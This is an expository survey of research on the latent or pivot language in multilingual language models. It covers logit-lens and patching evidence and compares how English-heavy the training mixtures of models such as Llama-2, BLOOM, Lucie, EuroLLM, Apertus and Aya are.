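# Latent language in balanced and deliberately multilingual language models

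## What a latent language is and how it is detected

A multilingual model's latent language is the language that a probe assigns to its middle layers. A probe is any method that estimates a property, here the language, from the model's internal vectors. The latent language may differ from the languages of both the prompt and the answer. The best-known case is Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 and trained on text that was about 90% English. When Llama-2 translates a French word into Chinese, its middle layers decode to the English word. Researchers call a language that appears this way between input and output a pivot language.

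Several groups have trained models on much flatter mixtures of languages. Among these models are BLOOM, from the international BigScience collaboration, Aya-23 from the company Cohere, the European EuroLLM, the French Lucie and the Swiss Apertus. There is no agreement on what their middle layers hold: still English, several languages depending on the input, or something that leans towards no language at all. Part of the dispute concerns the instruments, because nobody observes a latent language directly. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, treat it as a hidden variable $Z$ that ranges over a list $\mathcal{L}$ of candidate languages. From a vector $h$ at some layer, a probe yields only an estimate:

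$$q(\ell) \approx \Pr(Z = \ell \mid h), \quad \ell \in \mathcal{L}$$

The experimenter chooses both the list of candidates and the way of computing $q$, and both choices turn out to matter.

### From the prompt to the next token

All these models are decoder-only transformers, networks that take in a text and predict how it continues. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. A common English word is usually a single token, while a Russian or Estonian word usually takes several.

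The model looks up a vector for each token, and every layer then updates that vector. The vector that a model holds for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. If $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $j$, the update is

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

The function $f_j$ is the layer's computation, which consists of an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a small feedforward network. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector without changing the vector's number of entries. In the largest Llama-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, the hidden state has 8,192 entries at every layer.

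After the last layer $m$, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final prompt token by the unembedding, a matrix $U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(x_{n+1} = t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}}, \qquad z = U h_n^{(m)}$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

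### The logit lens

Nothing in this arithmetic requires the hidden state to come from the last layer. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the unembedding to a middle layer $j$ instead:

$$P_{\text{lens}}(t \mid h_n^{(j)}) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(U h_n^{(j)}\right)_t, \qquad j < m$$

(Most experimenters first apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector.) The output is the next-token distribution the model would give if it stopped at layer $j$.

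Applying the unembedding to a middle layer is not guaranteed to produce readable words, because the network could represent information there in a coordinate system that the unembedding can't decode. But each layer only adds to the hidden state it receives, so in many models the hidden states of the later layers stay close enough to the final coordinates to be decoded into readable words.

The lens can also miss part of the hidden state. Each logit is the dot product of the hidden state with one row of $U$, so any component orthogonal to all the rows has no effect on the logits, even if later layers depend on it. The word that the lens returns therefore reflects only the remaining component, which may be a small part of the hidden state.

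### English in the middle of Llama-2

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) started the debate with an experiment on Llama-2. The model's training text was 89.70% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though that still amounts to 2.6 billion of the two trillion tokens.

A decoded token can be attributed to a language only if the prompt has an obvious next word that belongs to that language alone. The token "an", for example, is unsuitable because it occurs in English, French and German. In the translation task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese equivalents, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", without its Chinese equivalent. In the cloze task, the prompt gave two solved examples, then a sentence with a missing word, such as a description of something that people give as a gift and find in gardens. In another task, the model only had to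 repeat a word. The team chose Chinese words that are a single token and whose English translation is also a single token. For French, German and Russian, they dropped every word that starts with the same token as its English counterpart, such as "photographier", which shares its first token with "photograph".

Many words can begin with more than one token. "Flower" may start with "f", "fl", "flow" or the whole word, each with or without a leading space. So the measure sums over all of them. If $w_\ell$ is the right answer in language $\ell$, then

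$$P(\text{lang} = \ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P_{\text{lens}}(t \mid h_n^{(j)})$$

These values need not add up to one across languages, since most of the probability may sit on tokens that begin neither word.

On translation and cloze prompts with Chinese answers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one got any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle the English word rose steeply and then declined. The Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it and shot up over the last five layers. For "fleur", the middle layers decoded to "flower" and the final layer to 花. In the 70-billion-parameter model Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

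| Layers | Entropy of the decoded distribution | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and a completely even distribution over 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits. The lens therefore returns something close to noise in the first 40 layers. Token energy measures how strongly a hidden state points towards output tokens, which affects how to interpret the English phase.

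The pattern held for French, German and Russian, and for Mistral-7B, a model from another family. It was weaker when the task was only to repeat a word, where Chinese rose as early as English. Wendler and colleagues suspect the tokenizer is the cause, because all the Chinese words in that test were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian words. Their Estonian test fits this explanation poorly, since only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, but Estonian also overtook English in the intermediate layers during the repetition task.

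### A tilted concept space, or translation into English and back

It is tempting to conclude that Llama-2 translates the prompt into English, works there and translates the result back. Wendler and colleagues reject that conclusion, and token energy is their main reason. With $\hat{U}$ for the unembedding with its rows scaled to length one, and $v$ for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they define it as

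$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{U}h \rVert^2 / \lVert h \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top} \rVert_F^2}$$

The measure divides the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors by the same average among the token vectors themselves, so a typical token scores around 100%. In the layers where English dominates, the hidden states score about 20%. Most of each hidden state there points in directions that have little to do with any output token, including English ones.

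They interpret the middle layers as working in an abstract "concept space". In this interpretation, the hidden state represents the concept of a flower, along with information about the context and the language to be produced. The English tokens for the concept lie closer to this state than those in other languages because the model was trained on so much English. English is therefore a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

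The difference is easy to miss because the logit lens gives the same output in both cases. For example, the French "vous", a polite "you", can be translated into Chinese as 您, while the familiar form is 你. A model that first produced the English word and translated from that would lose the politeness, because "you" covers both forms. A vector in concept space can decode to "you" at layer 50 and still lead to 您, because it can carry the politeness in directions the lens does not pick up. Low token energy fits the second explanation much better, but it shows only that the hidden state contains a good deal besides the English word. It does not show what the rest is, or whether the rest is also biased toward English.

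### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, generalise this picture to ordinary text and to inputs that are not language at all, such as code, images and sound. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience on which a central hub in the brain integrates meaning from the separate senses. Their hypothesis has two parts. The first is that a model maps inputs with the same meaning to similar hidden states: in the middle layers, a Chinese sentence lies closer to its English translation than to an unrelated English sentence. The second applies to models with a dominant training language. There the shared space is "anchored" in that language, so that the logit lens gives the next word in the dominant language a higher probability than the same word in the language of the text:

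$$P_{\text{lens}}(t_{\text{dominant}} \mid h) > P_{\text{lens}}(t_{\text{input}} \mid h)$$

Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states of 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs. Their cosine similarity rose above 0.8 in the middle layers, well above that of mismatched pairs. They also ran Chinese Wikipedia text through Llama-3. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English translation of the next token was more probable than the Chinese token. The middle layers of Baichuan-2, a Chinese model, were instead closer to Chinese tokens, even when it processed English text. The anchor therefore need not be English. A natural guess is that it is whichever language dominates the training text, but Baichuan-2 is weak evidence for this because its developers have not disclosed the proportions of its languages.

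### Three positions on balanced models

It is unclear from the hypothesis where the anchor lies when no language dominates. This can be tested with balanced models, which are trained from scratch on a mixture in which no language holds an overwhelming majority, though how even the mixture is varies a lot between models. Bayazit and colleagues found a first indication by repeating the summed-token measure on translation prompts in which English was neither source nor target. In Llama-2, the English word kept a relatively high probability across the layers. It was a weaker competitor in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus. This difference of degree is consistent with three quite different accounts.

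They come apart over a concrete case, such as translating the French "préparation" into the Chinese 准备.

If English remains the pivot, the middle layers should decode to the English "prepar", though perhaps more faintly than in Llama-2, and replacing French and Chinese with any other pair should not change this. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend this view in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, arguing that current models make key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the input and output languages. They include Aya-23 in this claim, although it was the least English-centred of the four models they examined.

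When several languages can serve as pivots, the one that appears depends on the model and on the source and target languages. French resembles English, and Chinese shares many characters with Japanese. If a model strong in English and Japanese translates the French word for "preparation" into Chinese, one would therefore expect English in the earlier middle layers, then the Japanese 準備, and finally the Chinese. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, call this stepwise shift a "probabilistic cascade". For this word, the middle layers of LLM-jp-3, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of English and Japanese text, decoded to 準備, while those of Llama-2 decoded to "prepar". Changing the source or target language tests whether the pivot depends on the language pair.

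The third account is that the middle layers are language-neutral, so no language should consistently dominate the lens output. The lens might return words from many languages, or symbols without a clear meaning, and the result should hardly vary with the language of the prompt. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this view, describing a concept space that is not necessarily aligned with any single language. This prediction is the hardest of the three to confirm because a lens that fails produces similar output, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) lists BLOOM among the models for which the logit lens gives no plausible predictions.

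Experiments on Llama-2 cannot show whether models pivot only through English or through several languages, using whichever strong language is nearest to the source or the target. English is Llama-2's only strong language, so both accounts predict what Wendler and colleagues found.

The choice of candidate languages also affects the result, because an experiment that scores only the English word and the target word cannot detect a Japanese pivot, however strong it is. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) therefore sums over synonyms in 13 languages, with a threshold of 0.1 to exclude false matches. Scoring only the first token of each word is another weakness, because different words can begin with the same token. Zhong and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a word.

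### Why a shared space need not be neutral

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating a shared space as if it were necessarily neutral. A space is shared if the same meaning looks similar in it whatever language it came from. It is neutral if it also lies no closer to one language than to the others. A shared space can therefore still lie closer to one language, such as English.

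The semantic hub hypothesis makes two separate claims, that languages share a representation space and that the shared representations lie near English. Similarity between French and Chinese hidden states is evidence for the first claim. Testing the second requires comparing the shared representations with the rows of the unembedding matrix. In Llama-2, the middle layers are both shared across languages and closer to English, so high similarity across languages in a balanced model is evidence of sharing but doesn't rule out an English pivot.

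*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer across layers in models that write out their reasoning before answering. The rank followed the same progression in every language, which suggests a common internal route. In R1-Qwen-32B, the hidden states for high-resource languages, those with plenty of training text, were also the most similar to the English ones. The paper interprets this as evidence that the route is centred on English, but it compared the other languages only with English. The high-resource languages might have been just as similar to French or Chinese, in which case the route would be centred on the high-resource languages as a group.

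Languages do not seem to need a dominant language in order to share representations. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models with different ratios of English to other languages and found shared representations even where English was absent or no language dominated. This removes one argument for the English pivot, that a model must have a leading language through which the others share representations. The shared representations in BLOOM or Apertus could still be closer to some languages than to others, and finding out requires comparing their distance to each language.

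### Patching and steering

A probe can detect an English representation in a hidden state even if the model never uses that representation. To test whether a representation affects the output, researchers change it and observe whether the output changes.

Activation patching does this by copying. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt $S$ and a target prompt $T$, and at layer $j$ overwrites a hidden state of the second run with one from the first:

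$$h_i^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

Any change in the output must then come from what the copied vector contained. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched a German-to-Italian prompt for "book" into a French-to-Chinese prompt for "lemon" in Llama-2. Patching in the early layers had no effect, and the model answered with the Chinese for "lemon". From about layer 12 it answered "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 "libro", the Italian for "book". The output language is therefore represented some layers before the concept, and patching can change the language without changing the concept.

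Patching can also be used to check the lens's results. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used both methods on the same prompts, and they gave largely the same results for the layers at which each script and language sets in. In translation from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the share of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. Because English was also the source language, this run alone cannot show whether the model was pivoting through English or echoing the prompt.

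A steering vector is a vector that the experimenter adds to the hidden states to push the output towards a topic, a mood or a language. The usual recipe takes the difference between the hidden states of two opposed words, and a factor $\gamma$ sets the strength:

$$h^{(j)} \leftarrow h^{(j)} + \gamma v, \qquad v = h^{(j)}(\text{love}) - h^{(j)}(\text{hate})$$

Steering can test whether a space is language-neutral, because $v$ can be built from words in any language and, in a neutral space, should work equally well whichever language it came from. Wu and colleagues steered the sentiment of Llama-3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts and judged English trigger words about as effective as words in the text's own language. The effects were small. The mean sentiment score for Spanish rose from 0.143 to 0.175 with Spanish words and to 0.159 with English ones, with a standard deviation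 across runs of about 0.03, and the Chinese words for "good" and "bad" did not raise the score of Chinese text. Schut and colleagues steered towards particular topic words and got a clearer, opposite result. Vectors made from English worked better than vectors made from the output language, which they take as evidence against a universal space.

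## How balanced the training mixtures really are

Researchers apply the word "balanced" to very different models. Zhong and colleagues define it as training from scratch on roughly equal amounts of text in two or more languages. But their balanced group includes Jais, an Arabic–English model trained on twice as much English as Arabic, and Baichuan-2, whose language proportions are undisclosed. An experiment on a balanced model can inform us about the role of English only if the experimenter knows how much English outweighed the other languages in the training text, and this takes some work to determine for several of the models in this debate.

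### Two measures of balance

The obvious measure is the English share, the percentage of pretraining tokens that are English. It is worth pairing with the ratio of English to the next-largest language. If $T_\ell$ is the number of training tokens in language $\ell$, and $T_{\text{code}}$ the number of tokens of programming code and mathematics, the two are

$$s = \frac{T_{\text{en}}}{\sum_{\ell} T_\ell + T_{\text{code}}}, \qquad r = \frac{T_{\text{en}}}{\max_{\ell \neq \text{en}} T_\ell}$$

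Training mixtures with similar shares of English can differ widely in how much text the second-largest language has. English makes up about a third of the training text for the French model Lucie and for the last tenth of EuroLLM's training. Lucie has almost exactly as much French as English, while EuroLLM's second-largest language has perhaps a fifth as much text as English. This difference matters when looking for a second pivot language, because a language with little text is unlikely to become one.

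English's share $s$ also depends on whether the developers count code in the total. If code and mathematics make up a fraction $c$ of the mixture, English makes up $s/(1-c)$ of the natural-language text, which is higher than $s$. The ratio is the same either way.

| Model | Natural languages | English share | English to next language | Code in the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 | mainly 2 | 45.8% | 0.9 to 1 (Japanese) | not stated |
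| Lucie-7B | 5 | 33.3% | 1.0 to 1 (French) | yes |
| BLOOM | 46 | 30% of bytes | 1.9 to 1 (Simplified Chinese) | yes; 34% without it |
| Jais | mainly 2 | 59.0% | 2.0 to 1 (Arabic) | not stated |
| EuroLLM, last 10% of training | 35 | 32.5% | about 5 to 1 (Spanish or French) | yes |
| EuroLLM, first 90% of training | 35 | 50% | about 8 to 1 (Spanish or French) | yes |
| Apertus 1.0 | 1,811 | about 56% | about 10 to 1 (Russian) | yes |
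| Llama-2 | English-dominated | 89.7% | several hundred to 1 | not stated |
| Aya-23 | 23 | undisclosed | unknown | – |
| Tiny Aya | over 70 | undisclosed | unknown | – |

Llama-2's training data is 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, a ratio of 690 to 1. A few languages have slightly more text than Chinese, so the ratio of English to the second-largest language is somewhat lower, but it is still in the hundreds. Every other model with known proportions is at least ten times closer to even.

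The figures are not strictly comparable, because developers count in different units. BLOOM's are in bytes, and the usual text encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Chinese character. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, and one that cuts a language into smaller pieces gives that language a higher count. In its developers' comparison, EuroLLM's tokenizer used fewer tokens per word than Llama-3's for most languages, but more for English. The same text would therefore have a different English share under each tokenizer. Differences of a few percentage points between models mean little, but changing the unit would not make a 10 to 1 ratio even.

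### Mixtures in which another language comes close

Lucie-7B is the clearest case of deliberate balance. Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, explain that the OpenLLM-France community wanted to offset the English bias of models such as Llama and decided early on to train on at least as much French as English. English and French each make up roughly 33% of the training text, and German, Spanish, Italian and programming code make up the rest. The French text includes parliamentary amendments, public speeches and old newspapers as well as web text, and the mixture also contains French sentences paired with their English translations. Zhong and colleagues give more exact figures of 33.3% English and 32.1% French, which would put French slightly behind English.

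LLM-jp-3 is the only model in the table in which English comes second. Zhong and colleagues report its training mixture as 48.6% Japanese, 45.8% English and 7.4% other text. These figures add up to 101.8%, so at least one is wrong. If only one is wrong, Japanese still leads, though possibly by only one point. The model is also practical for experiments because Japanese and English share no script, so a decoded Japanese word is hard to mistake for an English one, whereas French and English have many words in common.

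Jais's training mixture is 59.0% English, 29.4% Arabic and 11.6% other text. Its English share is about the same as that of Apertus, but the ratio of second-language text to English is about half in Jais and much lower in Apertus.

BLOOM is older and covers many more languages. BigScience trained it on a corpus called ROOTS, and *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists the size of every language in it. English accounts for 485 of about 1,614 gigabytes, followed by Simplified Chinese with 261, French with 208 and Spanish with 175, which is about as much as all the programming code. Portuguese and Arabic are much smaller, at 79 and 75. The top four languages make up 70% of the corpus, but English is less than twice the size of Chinese. This is the most even of the broad mixtures with published figures.

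BigScience chose the languages partly by which ones its participants spoke fluently. The organisers started with eight of the world's largest languages by number of speakers. They then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages, on the advice of language communities. Any group of three or more fluent participants could then add another language if they took charge of choosing its sources. The resulting list does not include German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Italian, though some German surely got in as stray passages on web pages.

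Wendler and colleagues tested Llama-2 on French, German, Russian and Chinese. BLOOM's training data includes plenty of French and Chinese, but its developers left out German and Russian. If someone runs the same test on BLOOM, a strange result for German might reflect the missing text and have little to do with pivots.

### Wide coverage with English far ahead

EuroLLM is a family of European models that covers the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others, among them Arabic, Chinese and Ukrainian. Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *EuroLLM-9B*, describe a mixture that changes during training:

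| Phase | Tokens | English | Code and mathematics | The other 34 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 trillion | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 2 | 400 billion | 32.5% | 7% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 40 billion | 32.5% | 23% | 44.5% |

The team gave English half of the first phase because most of the available text, including most of the good text, was English. It then cut the English share to make the model more multilingual. Because the first phase is much longer than the others, English still makes up about 48% of all training tokens. The group's earlier, smaller model, EuroLLM-1.7B, has the same distribution in the first two phases and no third phase.

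Only rounded shares are available for the other languages. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026), a study of EuroLLM-1.7B, lists Spanish and French at around 6% each, Chinese at 3–4%, Russian and Polish at 2–3%, and Estonian and Finnish at around 1%. Using the 6% figure, the ratio of English to Spanish or French is about 8 to 1 in the first phase, when English made up 50% of the mixture, and about 5 to 1 in the second, when it made up 32.5%.

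Both ratios are rough. Körner and colleagues give a single figure for Spanish and French across both phases, although the combined share of the non-English languages grew by a third in the second phase. If Spanish grew at the same rate, it reached about 8%, and the later ratio is closer to 4 to 1. They did not study German, which may well be the second-largest language in the mixture.

EuroLLM's mixture also favours English in a way that neither measure captures. Part of the training data is parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations. Subtracting the other categories from the total suggests that it makes up about 9% of the first phase. According to Körner and colleagues, this text pairs other languages mainly with English for the first 90% of training, and aligns many languages with one another only in the last 10%. For most of training, the data therefore included many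 translations between English and Polish or Spanish, but few directly from Polish into Spanish. A pivot through English could come from these pairings as easily as from the amount of English in the mixture.

Apertus covers the most languages. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports 15 trillion training tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English.

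The English share is not stated as one number, but it can be calculated from the list of training datasets. The first of five training stages uses 4,815 billion tokens of English web text, 3,557 billion of web text in other languages, and 267 billion of code and mathematics. English makes up 56% of this total, or 58% without the code and mathematics. In the later stages, English stays between 54% and 58%, while the other languages fall from 41% to 33% as the share of code and mathematics grows. The mathematics comes largely from English web pages, so these figures slightly understate the English share.

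The ratio takes one more step. The largest language in the non-English part is Russian, with 13.3% of the documents, just ahead of Mandarin Chinese with 12.7%. If Russian documents are about as long as the average, then

$$r \approx \frac{0.56}{0.41 \times 0.133} \approx 10$$

By this measure Apertus is less balanced than either phase of EuroLLM, despite having fifty times as many languages.

The number of languages in a training mixture gives almost no information about which of them could compete with English, because a mixture can cover many languages and still contain very little text in most of them. In Apertus, the 40 most common languages account for nearly 98% of the non-English documents, and the remaining 1,770 or so share about 1% of the whole mixture. BLOOM has a similar long tail. Of its 46 languages, 21 belong to the Niger-Congo family, and together they make up 0.4 gigabytes,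 or about 0.03% of the corpus. The smallest of them, Chitumbuka, has 170 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel.

However, a small share of a very large corpus can still be a lot of text. Russian makes up only about 5% of Apertus's training data, but that is nearly 800 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama-2's entire training set. Llama-2 was trained on only 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese. If a language needs a certain absolute amount of text before it can act as a pivot, a ratio of 10 to 1 may understate the competition that English faces in Apertus.

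### Newer releases and post-training

The names EuroLLM and Apertus each cover several models, and results for one may not hold for another. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes the largest EuroLLM so far, trained on about 4 trillion tokens in three phases. Its developers started from the 9B model's data, sorted the multilingual web text into three tiers by quality, and saved the best for the later phases. They also released that web text as the EuroWeb dataset. Their description of the pretraining data details the sources and filters but gives no percentages by language, so the 50% and 32.5% figures are only a reasonable guess for the 22B model.

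Apertus 1.5 continues the training of the 1.0 models, with 4 trillion further tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger, and adds images and audio. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the text mixture source by source. During the first two stages, English web pages and documents make up about 51% of the text, multilingual ones about 29%, and code and mathematics 15%. There is therefore 1.8 times as much English text as text in all other languages combined, up from 1.35 times in the first stage of Apertus 1.0. In the final stage, code and mathematics rise to 41%, and the shares of English and of the other languages both shrink. Apertus 1.5 thus favours English over other languages more than its predecessor did, even though the English share in the final stage, about 31%, is the lowest in the model's history.

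Developers then fine-tune their models on instructions and conversations, and this second mixture can be balanced quite differently. For the 22B EuroLLM, it is 60% English, 20% other languages and 20% code, mathematics and science. For Apertus 1.0, by contrast, 57% of the fine-tuning examples come from multilingual and regional collections, including 46,000 in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. The mixture for BLOOMZ, the fine-tuned version of BLOOM, stays close to the proportions of ROOTS. These datasets are tiny next to the trillions of pretraining tokens, but models train on them last. An experiment on a chat version therefore tests both mixtures, and a fair comparison between families would use the base models.

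### The Aya models and undisclosed mixtures

Cohere has released several Aya models with different origins. Aya-101 has 13 billion parameters and covers 101 languages. According to *Aya Model* (2024), Cohere made it by fine-tuning mT5, a multilingual model from Google. mT5 processes its input with one network and generates its output with another, unlike the decoder-only models in the rest of this debate. The later Aya models do not share Aya-101's coverage of 101 languages, and findings about Aya-101 do not carry over to them.

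Aya-23 is a decoder-only model with 8 or 35 billion parameters that covers 23 languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) reports that the Aya team chose to cover fewer languages in more depth after finding that adding too many hurt performance. Cohere did the pretraining and has not published the mixture. The public Aya Dataset, which people sometimes cite as the training data, consists of instructions and answers for fine-tuning. Aya Expanse followed in late 2024 with the same 23 languages and a reworked fine-tuning procedure, and its pretraining mixture is also unpublished.

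*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* classes Aya-23 as a model trained on balanced data. That may be true, but the evidence is indirect, mostly the list of supported languages and decent performance across them. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), for instance, reports results for all 23 languages after further preference training of the 8B model. Such results show that a model is usable in a language, but not how much of its training text was in that language. Good filtering, a better tokenizer or multilingual fine-tuning could each make up for a smaller share.

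Tiny Aya, from 2026, illustrates how little performance reveals about the mixture. It has 3.35 billion parameters, and its pretraining data span more than 70 languages, with deliberate emphasis on those with little text. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested whether it and five other model families assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to the same sentence with one wrong inflection. Guessing would give 50%. They grouped 101 languages by how much text each has on the web:

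| Text on the web | Languages | Tiny Aya (3.35B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 7 | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| High | 38 | 88.0% | 91.9% |
| Middle | 20 | 74.1% | 82.9% |
| Low or none | 36 | 62.1% | 65.0% |

The scores are for the base models. Chen and Jumelet conclude that Tiny Aya remains heavily skewed towards languages with plenty of text, despite its developers' aim of more equal support. The scores don't establish that the training mixture was skewed, and Cohere has not released the data. A perfectly even mixture over the model's 70 languages might produce similar scores, because the model is less than half the size of the Llama it trails and the test includes languages, such as Gothic, that are unlikely to be among the 70.

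Aya-23's English share is unknown, which also limits what the model can show about whether English leads because of its share. Testing that explanation requires knowing how the pull of English changes with the percentage. In the comparison by Bayazit and colleagues, Llama-2 and Apertus have known English shares of about 90% and 56%, while Aya-23's could lie between them or well below both. If Aya-23 shows little English in its middle layers, crediting its balanced data would be circular if the data is thought to be balanced partly because English looks weak inside the model.

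## The case that English remains the pivot

Training data spread more evenly across languages might weaken English in the middle layers without replacing it with another language. The best evidence comes from Aya-23. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* treats the model as balanced, although its pretraining mixture is unpublished. Two groups compared Aya-23 with more English-centric models, one using free writing and the other single-word translation. Both found less English in Aya-23, but still a lot.

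### English words behind sentences in other languages

Schut and colleagues studied open-ended writing, whereas most experiments on latent languages use prompts with one right answer. They built a dataset around 72 words, such as "animal", "money" and "thermodynamics", with ten prompts per word in each of five languages. Each prompt stops where the word could come next but doesn't have to. For example, "They adopted a" can continue with "animal" or with "daughter". OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the prompts, and native speakers corrected them.

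Four models then generated 720 sentences each. For every word in a sentence, the team applied the logit lens across the layers and collected the English words that appeared. GPT-4o picked the one closest in meaning to the generated word and graded the match from 1 to 5. Words graded 4 (a close synonym) or higher counted as "routed" through English. For example, "turned" earns a 5 as a match for the Dutch "bleek" ("turned out"), while "vessel" earns only a 3 for "vaas" ("vase"). The team checked 100 of the grades by hand.

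The models differ in how many languages their developers list as supported. Gemma-2 comes from Google and Mixtral from the French company Mistral.

| Model | Listed languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
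| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

The average share of generated words that have an English equivalent somewhere in the model's layers falls as the number of languages rises, but it is still half in Aya-23. This is the main support for the view that multilingual training weakens English's role as the pivot without eliminating it.

The Mandarin column is the most informative. It has the widest gap in the table, with Aya-23 scoring 41% and Gemma-2 71%. The tokenizers are unlikely to explain this gap, because they split the dataset's Mandarin words into nearly the same number of tokens on average, 1.47 for Aya-23 and 1.41 for Gemma-2.

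The Dutch column fits less well. Aya-23 has more English behind its Dutch sentences than Llama-3.1 does, 58% against 51%, even though Aya-23 supports Dutch and Llama-3.1 doesn't. Language coverage also makes it hard to explain why Mixtral has much more English than Llama-3.1 behind French and German, since both models support both languages. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations. That could explain Gemma-2, but Aya-23 has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and the lower average. Mixtral is smaller than Llama-3.1 only if one counts just the parameters active for each token. The four models differ in size, tokenizer and training data all at once, so the table can't isolate the effect of the language mixture.

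### What the count can miss

GPT-4o saw only English candidates. If the layers behind a German sentence contained the Dutch word as often as the English one, the result would be the same 50%. That is a real possibility in Aya-23, which, according to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, activates languages related to the ones it is translating. (The logit lens may also favour English by its construction, which would raise all four rows.)

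There is also no baseline for accidental matches. The lists in the grading instructions contain about a dozen English words and fragments, some of which seem to come from elsewhere in the sentence. For the Dutch "vrienden" (friends), in a sentence about a weekend with friends, the list includes "weekend", "her" and "families". The closest match, "families", earns only a 2 in the instructions. But a lenient grader with a dozen candidates will sometimes find a synonym by luck, and nobody has tested how often this happens by giving the grader the list for a different word.

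Homographs, words spelled the same in two languages, make the count less certain still. If the middle layers decode to "water" for a Dutch sentence, the word could be English or Dutch. Schut and colleagues shaded the part of each result that homographs might explain, and they acknowledge that the two cases can't be told apart. Of the 75 English word forms in their dataset, 14 are also in the Dutch list and about as many are in the French one. They count none for German, but only because German nouns are capitalized. The German list includes "Bank", "Bus", "Hand" and "Radio". Mandarin has no such overlap, so its 41% is the safest estimate for Aya-23. That is lower than the headline average but far from negligible.

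### Content words and function words

The English words are mostly nouns and verbs. When Llama-3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat sailing, English equivalents appeared internally for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for "du" or "le". Across all the sentences, English equivalents of prepositions, determiners and conjunctions were uncommon in both Llama-3.1 and Aya-23. The share of Aya-23's nouns and verbs with English equivalents must therefore be higher than its average of 50%.

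English content words can also appear early. For the Dutch prompt "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"), "growing" appeared in Llama-3.1's layers several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", another Dutch word for growing. Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that the model plans some of its words in English.

The English words "water" and "lake" appear, but "of" and "the" do not, which counts against the crude version of the English pivot, in which a model composes a complete English sentence and then translates it. Function words plausibly behave differently because the choice between "du" and "de la" depends on the gender of a French noun, and English has no equivalent. This leaves the narrower claim that a model determines the meaning of a sentence in English but takes its grammar from the output language.

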